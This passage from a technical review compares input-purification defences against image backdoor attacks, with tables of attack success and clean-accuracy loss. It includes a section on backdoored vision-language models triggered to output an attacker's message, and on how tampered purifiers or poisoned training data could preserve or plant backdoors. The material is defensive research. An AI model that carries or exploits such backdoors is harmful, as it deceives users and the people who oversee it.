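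The second stage is necessary for some global triggers. The low-frequency attack, LF, adds a smooth pattern to the whole image. It succeeded 94.4% of the time after the first stage alone and 11.1% after both. The success rate of SIG, whose pattern also extends across the image, fell from 95.3% to 22.6%, though filtering alone had cut it to 3.2%. The shrinking and enlarging in the first stage apparently made SIG's pattern harder to filter out.

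The full results for the version with the Real-ESRGAN super-resolution network are mixed. Each cell gives recovery accuracy, then attack success rate:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.1% / 2.4% | 43.6% / 54.4% |
| Blended | 83.8% / 2.3% | 65.7% / 17.7% |
| WaNet | 87.7% / 5.2% | 71.6% / 21.8% |
| SIG | 42.8% / 35.6% | 61.5% / 2.6% |
| LF | 89.3% / 1.6% | 77.7% / 0.0% |
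| Average of all ten attacks | 82.1% / 7.2% | 68.0% / 20.0% |

Lite-BD handles Blended and WaNet far better than BDMAE did in Chen and colleagues' tests. But it often fails on a plain patch on traffic signs, where BDMAE's average recovery accuracy was 96.0%. The patch comparison is rough because Sun and colleagues' patches were at most 3 × 3 pixels, while Lite-BD's patch was 6 × 6 on CIFAR-10 and may have been the same size on traffic signs.

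Lite-BD is also faster, at 0.05 seconds per image. Chen and colleagues measured 39.67 minutes for BDMAE on CIFAR-10, or about 0.24 seconds per image if that time covers the 10,000 test images. The two measurements may have used different hardware.

*Beyond Small Patches* stays closer to BDMAE's approach of finding a region and repainting it. Its method, TRIM, replaces the fixed grid of tokens with regions from a segmentation model, which divides the picture along visible boundaries. This lets TRIM treat a sticker as one object instead of assembling it from squares. TRIM tests each region by repainting it, using a diffusion model for large photographs and a simple fill from neighbouring pixels for small ones.

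On CIFAR-10, TRIM left attack success rates of 3.30% for BadNets, 1.16% for the label-consistent attack and 2.03% for a trigger made of several separate parts. The input-aware attack was again the hardest to remove, with a remaining success rate of 16.34%, slightly higher than BDMAE left in Sun and colleagues' tests. *Beyond Small Patches* does not include BDMAE in its comparisons and does not report recovery accuracy in its main tables.

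The paper also reports 6.13% for "Blended". This figure is probably not evidence about global triggers, because the results heading describes the triggers as 3 × 3 pixels. TRIM also never repaints a region larger than a quarter of the image, to avoid removing the main object, so it cannot directly treat a trigger blended over the whole image.

TRIM and BDMAE's label-based score share a weakness when an image contains two triggers. If either trigger alone is enough to produce the attacker's label, removing one at a time leaves the label unchanged, so neither looks suspicious. TRIM still reduced the success rate of such an attack to 3.45% in the one configuration tested, but *Beyond Small Patches* does not claim that this would hold for others. None of these results cover an attacker who designs a trigger to survive the purifier.

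### Patches in vision-language models

Moving BDMAE from classifiers to models that produce text weakens it even against patches. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images and writes captions. A triggered image made it output "You have been hacked lol." in place of its answer or, under TrojVLM and VLOOD, two attacks designed for such models, within it. ISSBA uses an invisible trigger that differs from image to image. The attacks succeeded at least 92% of the time without a defence. With BDMAE, the success rates were:

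| Dataset | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA | WaNet | TrojVLM | VLOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (questions) | 88.28% | 100% | 100% | 99.22% | 80.86% | 86.33% |
| OKVQA (questions) | 79.30% | 98.83% | 98.83% | 99.61% | 67.97% | 65.23% |
| COCO (captions) | 26.95% | 96.09% | 96.48% | 98.83% | 77.73% | 85.16% |
| Flickr8k (captions) | 62.50% | 96.09% | 87.50% | 99.61% | 44.53% | 51.95% |

The failures against Blended and WaNet repeat those on classifiers. The BadNets column is the surprise, because the trigger is an ordinary patch.

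Zhang and colleagues trace the backdoor to attention, the mechanism by which the model weighs parts of its input when it produces each word. In a triggered image, a few visual tokens draw attention away from the user's question. These tokens are the model's internal representations of image patches, not BDMAE's grid squares. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that changing pixels is not enough. But this cannot fully explain why a trigger patch survives BDMAE, because a completely repainted patch has none of its original pixels left to attract attention.

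Two other explanations are possible. BDMAE may have missed part of the patch, because it was built to compare single labels, whereas a model that writes sentences can change its wording after any repainting. Or the backdoor may respond to images without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues found that after another purifier, a spatial transformation, the model often gave the attacker's output even for clean images. If repainting has the same effect, finding the patch more accurately would not be enough to prevent that output.

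Zhang and colleagues' own defence, CleanSight, does not change the pixels. It compares how much attention the model gives to the image and to the text, and when the ratio is abnormal, it removes the visual tokens that receive the most attention. The attack success rate was at most 4.74% in all 24 combinations of attack and dataset. These included Blended and WaNet, since a trigger spread over the whole image can still concentrate attention on particular tokens. Choosing the right tokens is essential, because when they removed 90% of the visual tokens at random, BadNets still succeeded every time.

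In *PurMM*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues also set suspicious visual tokens to zero instead of repainting them, but they assume the trigger is small and local, and they tested a black square in the centre of the image.

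## What clean data and model access does each method need?

The table lists the images and model access each method used on CIFAR-10, except for the 2017 autoencoder, which Liu and colleagues tested on MNIST. "Attempted" marks methods whose main evidence is the attack success rate, not recovery accuracy.

| Method | Clean images | Labels | Access to the classifier | What the defender trains | True label of triggered images |
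|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 autoencoder | 60,000 | None | Black-box | Autoencoder | Not attempted |
| Variational and adversarial filters | 7,000 | All images | Gradients | Filter, plus a trigger generator for the adversarial one | Recovered |
| Februus | 50,000, plus a held-out set | Held-out set only | Gradients | GAN | Recovered |
| BTI-DBF(P) | 2,500 | All images | Gradients and internal features | Feature mask, trigger generator and U-Net | Attempted |
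| DeepSweep | 10,000 | All images | Weights the defender can change | The classifier itself | Attempted |
| REFINE | 50,000 | None | Gradients, or confidence scores with a surrogate | U-Net | Attempted |
| BDMAE | None for the task | None | Final label only | Nothing, given a public masked autoencoder | Recovered |

DeepSweep's search for good operations also used three backdoored classifiers with known triggers. A later defender can reuse the operations without repeating the search, but still needs the 10,000 images for retraining.

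Februus may need less clean data than the figure given for it. Doan and colleagues had only 4,591 training images of Belgian traffic signs, compared with 35,288 of German ones, but Februus lowered clean accuracy by similar amounts on both: 1.44 points on the Belgian signs and 1.65 on the German ones. Traffic signs look much alike, so a GAN for more varied photographs might need more images.

### Training the filters on fewer images

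Do and colleagues trained their filters on 70% of the CIFAR-10 test set and kept the rest for evaluation. They then cut the training images to as little as a twentieth and tested the filters against the input-aware attack. Each cell gives the loss on clean images in percentage points, the attack success rate and the loss on triggered images:

| Training images | Variational filter | Adversarial filter |
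|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 7.67 / 3.07% / 12.38 | 5.28 / 5.30% / 11.87 |
| 1,400 | 8.97 / 3.70% / 14.73 | 6.17 / 4.56% / 12.57 |
| 700 | 9.37 / 3.44% / 15.03 | 5.77 / 8.48% / 14.50 |
| 350 | 11.27 / 4.67% / 17.87 | 7.83 / 12.96% / 19.93 |

With 350 images, or about 35 per class, the variational filter blocks the attack almost as well as before. The adversarial filter lets through more than twice as many attacks, though it still harms clean images less.

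In these runs, the total number of training steps stayed the same, so the filter was trained on each of the 350 images 20 times as often. When Do and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data at 600, both filters stopped training too early. With 350 images, the loss on clean images was 27.80 points for the variational filter and 26.13 for the adversarial one. The attack success rate stayed below 6% because the undertrained filters could not yet rebuild either photographs or triggers.

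One person could label 350 photographs in an afternoon, so needing labels is not much of an obstacle at this scale. Needing gradients is a bigger obstacle, because more images cannot make up for a lack of access to the model. The experiment also covers only one attack, and triggers that blend in a whole picture were already harder for the variational filter.

### REFINE with less data, different data and no gradients

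REFINE needs far more images. Chen and colleagues varied the share of the CIFAR-10 training set available to the U-Net, using a classifier with a BadNets backdoor. The last row comes from a separate run with a slightly less accurate classifier:

| Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy before / after | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.31% / 91.20% | 0.86% |
| 40,000 | 92.31% / 90.22% | 1.05% |
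| 30,000 | 92.31% / 89.53% | 1.21% |
| 20,000 | 92.31% / 87.81% | 1.11% |
| 10,000 | 92.31% / 83.93% | 2.21% |
| 5,000 | 91.18% / 78.02% | 2.90% |

Reducing the data to 10,000 images raises the loss from 1.1 points to 8.4, a decline Chen and colleagues call slight. The adversarial filter lost less than that with 350 images. We would expect this if REFINE's U-Net does much of the classifying itself, since learning to tell ten classes apart takes more examples than learning to copy a picture.

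The U-Net can also learn from a different dataset. When Chen and colleagues trained it on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.18% to 88.39% and the attack success rate fell to 1.40%. When REFINE used CIFAR-10 images, a classifier with the same starting accuracy fell only to 90.50%, so the change of dataset lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

This is a mild test, however, because CINIC-10 combines the CIFAR-10 images with shrunken photographs from ImageNet, and Chen and colleagues do not mention removing the overlap. CINIC-10 is also several times larger than CIFAR-10, which may have offset some of the harm from the unfamiliar photographs.

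The black-box variant of REFINE, which trains the U-Net through a surrogate classifier, lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 to 4.1 points across the seven attacks, compared with 0.8 to 3.0 points in the main white-box tests.

The surrogate learns from confidence scores, so this variant of REFINE does not work as described if the service returns only labels. BDMAE needs only labels, but it may use more queries. It makes 47 queries per image. REFINE makes one per image, plus 50,000 in advance if the defender queries each of 50,000 training images once and stores the answers. REFINE therefore uses fewer queries in total after about 1,100 images.

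Training time is a smaller concern. Chen and colleagues measured 36.70 minutes for REFINE on CIFAR-10 and 15.49 for BTI-DBF(P), on one graphics card. (Their discussion of limitations describes REFINE's cost as significantly lower than that of methods based on trigger inversion, which these timings contradict.)

### Clean images that differ from the training set

A defender who bought a classifier may have no images from its training set. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this matters when repairing a backdoored classifier, so it gives only indirect evidence about methods that rebuild the input images.

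They gave each repair method a clean set 5% the size of the original training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, and changed only where the images came from. The table shows clean accuracy after repair of a classifier with a BadNets backdoor. FT-SAM is a variant of fine-tuning, ANP prunes neurons, and NPD inserts a filter layer into the classifier:

| Source of the clean images | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | ANP | NPD |
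|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the training set | 88.72% | 90.20% | 89.03% | 87.85% |
| Same kind of images, brightness altered | 88.23% | 89.72% | 86.91% | 87.58% |
| Output of a generative model | 86.19% | 87.82% | 88.44% | 87.30% |
| Shrunken ImageNet photographs | 76.42% | 79.66% | 82.74% | 84.33% |

The attack success rate was at most 3.23% in all 16 cases, so the unfamiliar images lowered accuracy without weakening the defence. A defender whose only clean images are ImageNet photographs could easily miss this drop, because they have nothing suitable for measuring accuracy on the real task.

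NPD, the closest of these methods to a purifier, lost the least from the change to ImageNet photographs, 3.5 points compared with 12.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues observe that methods that change the classifier only slightly are less sensitive to the choice of images. A purifier in front of the classifier does not change the classifier's weights, but it can still distort every image that passes through it.

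Judging by the linear autoencoder, clean data that is too narrow can reduce clean accuracy, and data that is too broad can weaken security. If the defender's photographs of traffic signs all come from sunny days, overall brightness hardly varies among them, so the autoencoder may drop that direction and rebuild a sign photographed at dusk as if it were noon. If the defender instead collects photographs of everything from animals to buildings, the autoencoder has to keep more directions and will let more triggers through.

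Chen and colleagues expect generative models to make unlabelled images easy to obtain. The CIFAR-10 results give this some support, since the four repair methods lost at most 2.5 points when they used generated images. But on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, clean accuracy was only 15.39% after repair by FT-SAM with generated images.

Wei and colleagues also propose a remedy, Guided Input Calibration. It changes each pixel of a clean image by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the suspect classifier becomes more confident of the correct label. This raised the Tiny ImageNet figure to 39.62%, and the figure for fine-tuning with ImageNet photographs from 76.42% to 85.06%. A defender could also calibrate images before training a purifier on them, though Wei and colleagues did not try this. Calibration needs labels and gradients, so a black-box defender cannot use it.

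### The data behind BDMAE

Sun and colleagues write that BDMAE needs no additional training images for a particular task. This is true for the person who deploys it, but its masked autoencoder has already been trained on ImageNet. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs, roughly 20 times as many images as the 2017 autoencoder used.

The arrangement still saves work, because many defenders can use the same public model. Februus instead needs a GAN for each dataset. Sun and colleagues could not test it on ImageNet because its designers had not released a GAN for that dataset.

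This advantage extends to some tasks that differ from ImageNet, as BDMAE coped with both traffic signs and close-up faces. With the larger masked autoencoder, clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on German traffic signs, but by 12.8 points on 100 classes of ImageNet itself. The amount of fine detail the model has to predict therefore matters more than its familiarity with the subject. The traffic signs were only 32 pixels wide, so there was little detail to get wrong.

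BDMAE's thresholds adapt to detailed photographs, but a defender who has a new kind of image and no triggered examples cannot check whether the thresholds suit those images.

Sun and colleagues did not test BDMAE on medical or satellite images. These images pose a problem largely unrelated to the masked autoencoder's training data. BDMAE assumes that the object fills much of the picture and that a small region that decides the label is probably a trigger, but in a medical scan that region may show the disease.

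Suppose a classifier labels a scan "tumour" because of one bright spot that fits inside a single token. When a mask hides the spot, the masked autoencoder fills the gap with ordinary tissue and the label changes to "healthy". Under the idealised assumptions used earlier for a one-token trigger, the spot's label-based score starts at 0.75 and rises by 0.50 during refinement. Even if its image-based score is zero, the average of the two scores is about 0.63, which is above the highest threshold of 0.60. BDMAE would therefore replace the tumour with ordinary tissue in all five final restorations and return "healthy".

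Training a masked autoencoder on scans would not solve this, and might make it worse by producing more convincing healthy tissue. The same problem arises with a satellite picture labelled "ship" because of one vessel on open water. Februus also has this problem, because it cuts out whichever region most influenced the prediction.

### Triggers in the defender's own images

Every method in the table that trains on the defender's images assumes that those images contain no triggers. Wei and colleagues found that images from the classifier's own training set preserved clean accuracy best, but an attacker is also most likely to have planted triggers in that set. In their experiments, they left out the images they knew carried a trigger, but a real defender would have to find those images first.

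The linear variational filter gives an idea of how many triggered images it takes to do harm. It drops any direction whose variance is below 0.5 and keeps a share of 1 − 0.5 / variance in the others. Consider a white 3 × 3 patch in a corner that is otherwise always black. The patch changes nine pixels by 1, so if a share s of the training images carries it, the variance in its direction is 9 · s · (1 − s):

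| Training images with the patch | Variance | Share of the patch that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 38% |
| 20% | 1.44 | 65% |

The filter still works if a few of its training images contain the trigger, but when more than about 6% do, it begins to learn the patch as a normal part of images. Attackers in published experiments often poison 10% of a training set, so a filter trained on such a set would let part of this patch through.

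The labels on triggered images affect whether the classification loss used to train Do and colleagues' filters favors keeping or removing the trigger. If a triggered picture of a dog keeps the attacker's label "bird", the loss favors keeping the trigger, but it favors removing the trigger if someone checks the images by hand and corrects the label to "dog".

REFINE cannot benefit from such a check because it takes its labels from the backdoored classifier. If a picture of a dog contains the trigger, the classifier predicts "bird", and this becomes the pseudo-label. The U-Net then learns to rewrite pictures with the trigger so that the final answer is "bird". The permutation does not prevent this because the U-Net learns to compensate for it, so the defender trains the original attack into the U-Net. Chen and colleagues assume a clean dataset and do not test this case. The problem could be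 serious even at low poisoning rates, since very few poisoned images can be enough to plant a backdoor.

### Purifiers from an untrusted source

A downloaded purifier, like a downloaded classifier, may have been tampered with. Doan and colleagues consider attackers who know exactly how Februus restores images, but assume that these attackers cannot tamper with the training of the GAN. That assumption is reasonable if defenders train the GAN themselves, but less so if they download it. The same concern applies to BDMAE, whose main attraction is that the defender can download its network already trained.

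The types of network used in these purifiers can themselves carry backdoors. Chen and colleagues cite published attacks on diffusion models, which ZIP uses to restore images, and on vision transformers, which masked autoencoders use. These attacks show that the components are vulnerable, but not that an attacker can defeat a purifier that contains them.

The simplest malicious purifier would rebuild ordinary pictures well and copy one particular trigger. Tests on clean images would not expose it, just as they did not expose Do and colleagues' filter D, which copied triggers by accident. An attacker could also make the purifier respond to a sticker by redrawing a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The classifier itself could have no backdoor, in which case the defender would introduce one by adding the purifier.

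A malicious restorer has less opportunity to interfere in Februus and BDMAE than in a whole-image purifier, because it fills only the hidden region and receives no pixels from that region. If the defence hides the attacker's sticker, the restorer's input contains no trace of it, so the attacker would need another cue that stays visible.

Chen and colleagues advise users worried about stronger attacks to use only trusted pre-trained models. Someone with a trusted source of classifiers would not need a purifier, but trust may be easier to establish for one public masked autoencoder that many people examine than for a specialised classifier from a single vendor. Getting the purifier and classifier from unrelated suppliers also helps, because a purifier's maker who does not know the classifier's trigger cannot train the purifier to preserve it. Separate suppliers do not stop a purifier that redraws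 the sign by itself.

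## How much clean accuracy does reconstruction cost?

BDMAE lowers clean accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10's small images, but by almost 13 points on larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The reconstructed photographs usually still show the same object, so the loss depends on which details the classifier relies on as well as how closely the purifier reproduces the image.

### How a small pixel error changes a label

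Suppose a classifier distinguishes two similar dog breeds by how coarse their coats are. It takes four neighbouring pixels, adds the first and third, subtracts the second and fourth, and answers "coarse" if the result is above 0.2:

| | Pixels | Squared error | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | Coarse |
| Smoothed | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | Smooth |
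| Brightened | 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.4 | Coarse |

The two altered versions are equally far from the original, but only the smoothed one gets the wrong label. Purifiers also tend to smooth images. They usually lose fine texture first, much as the linear autoencoder drops the directions in which its training images vary least, and similar classes may differ in little besides texture.

A purifier that adds sharp detail can do the same harm, because the detail may be wrong. When Sun and colleagues ran the diffusion-based purifier DiffPure on faces, it changed people's expressions and features. On traffic signs, it sometimes failed to restore the digits.

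The classifier also wasn't trained on rebuilt images, so it never learned to ignore a purifier's typical errors. Retraining the classifier on distorted images reduced this problem in the DeepSweep experiments.

Reconstruction can change the predicted label of a clean image even when the damage is hard to see. *Beyond Small Patches* counts the clean images on which TRIM leaves artefacts, using two measures of image similarity and a manual check of flagged cases. On ten ImageNet classes, TRIM left artefacts on between 1.0% and 1.6% of clean images at the settings on either side of the default. Yet clean accuracy fell by 4.8 points on average, from 81.58% to 76.81%.

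### BDMAE's losses

These are Sun and colleagues' results for clean images on backdoored classifiers, averaged over the BadNets triggers:

| Dataset | Classes | No defence | Smaller masked autoencoder | Larger one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.3% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| VGGFace2 | 170 | 95.5% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 89.5% | 79.9% | 83.9% |
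| ImageNet | 50 | 84.0% | 61.7% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 82.3% | 59.0% | 69.5% |

With the larger model, the loss in clean accuracy on the three ImageNet subsets grows from 5.6 points with ten classes to 12.8 with 100, even though the photographs are the same size. More classes leave more chances of confusing two similar ones. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since the face classifier distinguishes 170 people and lost only 2.6 points. Faces may be easier to reconstruct because they all have the same layout.

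Image size also affects how much BDMAE repaints. Its image-based score compares the original and restored images in small windows. Sun and colleagues explain that in an image 32 pixels wide, a window usually covers a good part of the object, which the masked autoencoder restores well. In an image 224 pixels wide, a window may cover only background or fine detail, where the two versions can differ so much that their similarity is negative and the score exceeds 1.

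Because BDMAE averages its two scores, a token with an image-based score of 0.8 reaches the lowest threshold even if its label-based score is zero. The adaptive thresholds limit how much BDMAE repaints, but it can still repaint up to a quarter of a clean photograph.

A better restorer improves clean accuracy considerably. The larger masked autoencoder, which has twice as many encoder layers as the smaller one, raised clean accuracy on the 100-class subset by 10.5 points but needs more computation for every image.

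Reconstruction lowers clean accuracy by about as much when the classifier has no backdoor. With the larger model, the accuracy of these classifiers fell from 93.8% to 93.3% on CIFAR-10, from 84.2% to 72.5% on 50 ImageNet classes, and from 82.7% to 69.8% on 100 ImageNet classes. Sun and colleagues write that accuracy on clean models is "minimally affected", which is true on CIFAR-10 but not on either ImageNet subset.

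Chen and colleagues found similar losses when they re-tested BDMAE on 50 ImageNet classes with a less accurate classifier. Clean accuracy fell from 65.42% to 53.64% under BadNets, and the loss ranged from 8.9 to 15.0 points across their seven attacks. BDMAE lost more accuracy than either ShrinkPad or ZIP under every attack. On CIFAR-10, however, it lost only 0.7 to 3.7 points, while ZIP lost 9.3 to 15.5, so a purifier's ranking on small images is a poor predictor of its ranking on larger ones.

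In both re-tests, BDMAE's largest loss was on the classifier with the WaNet backdoor. *Lite-BD* reports a similar pattern on Fashion-MNIST. The version with Real-ESRGAN lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 77.6% under BadNets, but from 94.9% to 54.7% under BPPAttack, whose trigger is a subtle reduction in the number of colour levels. As with Do and colleagues' reconstruction-only filter, small errors in the rebuilt images may be activating the backdoor. If so, the loss of clean accuracy depends partly on the backdoor, which the defender doesn't know.

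### Why triggered photographs did better than clean ones

On the 100-class subset, triggered images did better after purification than clean ones. The advantage almost disappears when the classifier has no backdoor:

| Classifier | Masked autoencoder | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Smaller | 59.0% | 67.9% |
| Backdoored | Larger | 69.5% | 73.9% |
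| No backdoor | Smaller | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| No backdoor | Larger | 69.8% | 70.1% |

Sun and colleagues do not explain the difference. The possible explanation below is inferred from the scoring rule, and nobody has tested it directly.

A classifier may identify a bird in a clean photograph by its beak. When a mask hides the beak, the masked autoencoder may paint the beak of another species, which changes the label. The tokens over the beak therefore get high label-based scores, and BDMAE repaints the part of the image that the classifier relies on most.

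If the photograph contains a trigger, the classifier gives the attacker's label whenever the trigger is visible, whether or not the beak is. When a mask hides the trigger, the label changes regardless of what else the mask hides. So the beak scores no higher than a piece of sky, and BDMAE repaints the trigger and some other tokens without targeting the beak in particular.

This would explain why the advantage requires a working backdoor. It also fits the earlier test with one icon as the trigger, where the label-based score alone gave higher accuracy on triggered images than on clean ones. Februus, which cuts out the region that most influences the prediction, produced a much larger gap in the same direction on faces.

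### Hiding more of the image

On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a BadNets backdoor, Chen and colleagues varied the share of each image that BDMAE hides before reconstruction. As the share rose, both the attack success rate and clean accuracy fell. Both also fell when they increased the padding in ShrinkPad.

Hiding more tokens covers the whole trigger more often, but leaves fewer visible tokens to restore the object from. The best masking ratio therefore depends on the size of the trigger, which a blind defender doesn't know.

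In a plot of the classifier's internal features for images of one class, stronger settings moved the centre of the clean images further from its original position, so the alteration affected more than the trigger. However, the experiment covers only one small trigger on small pictures, where BDMAE loses the least clean accuracy.

### Larger images and stronger classifiers

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, tested whether a purifier with several specialised stages can lose less clean accuracy. Their system uses one network to find patches and another to repaint them. A third network estimates any faint pattern blended over the image, and the system subtracts it. It then adds a little noise, which a diffusion model removes. The defender doesn't query the classifier, but needs to train the networks on clean images like those in the task.

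They compared it with SampDetox and ZIP on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, and on Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, here at 160 × 160 pixels. The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, over 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the others:

| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
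|---|---|---|---|
| BDFirewall | 4.3 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| SampDetox | 6.1 | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| ZIP | 14.8 | 21.1 | 13.9 |

All three lost more clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the images are the same size, and all three lost least on the largest images. Larger images therefore don't in themselves increase the loss. TRIM also lost less on large photographs (4.8 points) than on CIFAR-10 (6.1 points), with ten classes in both cases.

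None of these tests used large photographs with 100 similar classes, the setting where BDMAE lost the most clean accuracy, so they don't show that a trained purifier would avoid that loss. BDFirewall also depends on suitable training images. When Li and colleagues trained its networks on CIFAR-100 and used them on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by another 5.3 points on average.

More accurate classifiers do not always lose less clean accuracy. Averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, BDFirewall lowered a vision transformer's clean accuracy by 2.4 points from 95.6%, a ResNet-34's by 5.5 points from 92.3%, and a small MobileNetV2's by 3.1 points from 81.6%. In Sun and colleagues' tests on faces, BDMAE lowered clean accuracy by 6.0 points for VGG16, an older design, and by 2.6 points for ResNet50.

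### When is it worth purifying every image?

A blind defender purifies every image, so the gain on triggered images has to outweigh the loss on clean ones. If a share p of the inputs carries a trigger, purification raises overall accuracy when

p · (gain in recovery accuracy) > (1 − p) · (loss of clean accuracy)

The break-even share is therefore

p = loss / (loss + gain)

On CIFAR-10, BDMAE with the larger model loses 0.6 points on clean images and raises recovery accuracy from 0.9% to 91.1%, a gain of 90.2 points. The break-even share is 0.6 / 90.8, or about 0.7%. The same calculation for the other datasets gives:

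| Dataset | Loss on clean images | Gain on triggered images | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 0.1 | 94.6 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 90.2 | 0.7% |
| VGGFace2 | 2.6 | 91.8 | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 5.6 | 74.0 | 7% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 11.4 | 75.6 | 13% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 12.8 | 73.7 | 15% |

On the traffic signs, reconstruction is worth the loss in clean accuracy if as few as one image in a thousand carries a trigger. On the 100-class subset, about one in seven would have to carry one, which seems unlikely outside a sustained attack.

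These figures assume that the classifier has a backdoor. If it has none, BDMAE lowers accuracy on both clean and triggered images, so it isn't worth using whatever the share of triggered inputs. If a defender thinks there is an even chance of a backdoor, about 29% of inputs must be triggered for BDMAE to be worth using on the 100-class subset. If the chance is one in ten, it would not be worth using even if every input were triggered.

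The calculation also assumes that BDMAE can remove the trigger. When Chen and colleagues tested it against WaNet on 50 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy fell by 15.0 points and the attack still succeeded 94.82% of the time. The model could therefore have classified at most 5.18% of the triggered images correctly, so the break-even share is at least 74%.

Finally, the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. An attacker can choose the image, the moment and the wrong label, so a targeted error may do far more harm than an ordinary one. Reading a stop sign as a speed limit, for example, can cause a crash. If a targeted error does ten times as much harm as any other, the break-even share on the 100-class subset falls from 15% to about 1.3%. At a hundred times the harm, it is about 0.13%, and the decision depends more on what the attacker could do with the wrong label than on the loss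 of accuracy.

### What each remedy gives up

Repainting only suspicious regions preserves most of a clean image, but gives up protection against triggers that cover all of it. The defender also has to decide how large a region to repaint. *Beyond Small Patches* varied the largest region that TRIM may repaint, as a share of the image, on ten ImageNet classes:

| Largest region | Clean images with artefacts | Attack success rate |
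|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 4.5% | 10.6% |

A strict limit leaves some triggers in place, while a loose one damages more clean images. The attack success rate also rises again above 30%, and the paper doesn't explain why.

A classification loss, as in Do and colleagues' filters, penalises only the reconstruction errors that change labels. It requires gradients, and it protects clean accuracy but doesn't necessarily remove triggers. When Chen and colleagues trained REFINE's U-Net on CIFAR-10 without permuting the labels, clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points under all seven attacks, but most of the attacks still worked. The loss therefore has to be combined with something that makes the input harder to copy, such as a bottleneck or synthetic triggers, though a bottleneck again lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

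Filtering-then-Contrasting discards inputs whose label changes after purification. This prevents the purifier from introducing wrong labels, but leaves those inputs without an answer. With BDMAE on the 100-class subset, the same rule would discard at least 12.8% of clean images, because BDMAE changes at least that share of labels from correct to wrong.

*Lite-BD* discards nothing, because it uses the original image when no alteration changes the label. This protects clean images with stable labels, but each extra alteration could change the label by mistake. Average clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.7% to 73.4% on Fashion-MNIST, so at least a fifth of the clean Fashion-MNIST images changed label.

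Adapting the classifier to altered images, as DeepSweep does, allows stronger purification. Sun and colleagues rule this out in the black-box setting because it requires clean images and weights that the defender can change. REFINE instead transforms the input and changes which class each of the classifier's outputs stands for. On the 50-class classifier with a BadNets backdoor, clean accuracy was 53.64% with BDMAE and 66.27% with REFINE, which was slightly higher than with no defence. But REFINE requires the defender to train a U-Net for that classifier on a large set of clean images.
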